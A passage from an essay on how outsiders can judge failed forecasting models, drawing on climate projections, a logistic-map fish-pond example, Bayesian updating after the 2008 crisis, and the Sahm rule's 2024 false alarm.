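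A better-known case is the argument that climate projections for 2100 must be worthless because weather forecasts fail after about two weeks. The premise is roughly true, because beyond that point the butterfly effect makes a forecast for a particular day no better than the seasonal average. But climate projections describe averages over decades, which can be predictable even when individual days are not.

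The fish-pond equation of Frigg and colleagues, $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, is a small example. Here $x_t$ is the number of fish in week $t$ as a fraction of the pond's capacity. An error of 0.001 in the first count grows to about half the possible range after nine weeks, so nobody can forecast the number in week 20. But from almost any starting number, the long-run average is exactly half the pond's capacity, and the number is below a quarter of capacity in one week out of three. Shrinking the pond's capacity from 1,000 fish to 800 lowers the average from 500 to 400, so a forecaster can predict the effect of shrinking the pond without being able to predict the number in any particular week.

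This answers the argument from weather, but it doesn't show that climate models are right. A forecaster with a wrong equation can get the average wrong too, and the reasons to worry about clouds and aerosols still apply. Climate models should be judged by their own kind of prediction. In early 1992 James Hansen and colleagues predicted that dust and gas from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius, and it cooled by about that much. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the projected and actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

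Like Lucas's defense, that correction excuses a forecast because its condition did not hold. But the modelers had published their emissions assumptions with the projections, and Hausfather and colleagues could estimate what actually happened and check the result.

Another mistake is to collect only the failures. If a forecaster gives 200 ranges that each have a 95 percent chance of containing the truth, a critic can still list about ten misses and a defender about 190 successes. We can't judge from either list alone whether ten misses is too many. Kay makes a similar mistake when he recommends journalists' accounts of the people who predicted the crisis, because journalists wrote about those people only after they had been right. If a thousand investors each had a 2 percent chance of predicting it by luck, about 20 of them would have done so.

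Critics also use one failure to dismiss a whole field. How far the doubt should spread depends on what the other models share with the one that failed. Suppose economists were 90 percent sure that they could safely leave banks out of a forecasting model. Suppose also that a failure as bad as 2008 had a 10 percent chance if they were right and an 80 percent chance if they were wrong. After the failure, their confidence should fall to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or 53 percent. The same doubt applies to every other model that leaves out banks. A study of how minimum wages affect hiring doesn't depend on that assumption, so the crisis is little reason to distrust it.

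Lucas was therefore right to complain about people who used the crisis to repeat criticisms they had been making for years. But Kay's central charge was that macroeconomists relied on one family of models that shared the same unrealistic assumptions. If that is correct, the crisis should raise doubts about much of macroeconomics.

### What an outsider can ask

Someone who can't judge the equations can still ask whether anyone stated the limit before the failure, since a date is usually easy to check. But a forecaster can make this test too easy by listing many caveats, one of which will fit whatever goes wrong, so it also helps to ask what reason was given. In *The Sahm rule*, a post from around New Year 2023, Sahm wrote that the rule might break because households had unusually large savings, which could keep them spending even if some people lost their jobs. In 2024 she blamed labor supply.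 Both could be true, but savings would explain why a real rise in layoffs didn't spread, whereas labor supply would mean that much of the rise in unemployment didn't come from layoffs.

The next question is whether the new limit predicts anything. "It works except in a crisis" predicts very little unless someone can say beforehand what counts as a crisis. "It will miss recessions when the labor force is shrinking" gives people a specific condition to watch for. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has no deadline, because a theory that has predicted nothing new for decades might still predict something new next year. This is a problem for anyone who wants a rule for when scientists should abandon a theory, but it matters less to an outsider, who only has to decide whether to rely on the theory now.

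Users may also have ignored a limit that the model's maker stated clearly. In a newspaper column in late 2022, the economist Larry Summers cited the Sahm rule as showing that whenever unemployment rises by more than half a point within a year, it goes on to rise by two. Sahm replied that the rule was an empirical regularity, not a law of nature. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, similarly called it a "statistical regularity" two days before the false alarm. Investors who sold shares in a hurry did not treat it that way.

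A failure can do harm even when people respect the limit. If Congress had adopted Sahm's original plan, the government would have sent out payments worth 0.7 percent of GDP, or about $200 billion, after July 2024, even though there was no recession. For other users, the problem is a missing signal. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that people design such rules to avoid false alarms, so there is some risk of recession even when a rule gives no signal. That makes the rules useful for responding to a recession but much less useful to a central bank trying to prevent one.

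Finally, an outsider can ask whether a rival does better on both the case that failed and the old successes. Critics often have a rival that explains the failure because they built it with that failure in mind. Asaph Hall's change to the law of gravity fitted Mercury but failed for the Moon. The models that economists improved after 2008 had a milder form of this problem. In 2016 Del Negro, Raiden Hasegawa and Schorfheide compared forecasts from a model with financial stress and one without it. The model with financial stress did better in periods of turmoil and worse in calm ones, so it could not just replace the old model. The three tried combining the models, with weights that changed according to how well each had been forecasting lately.
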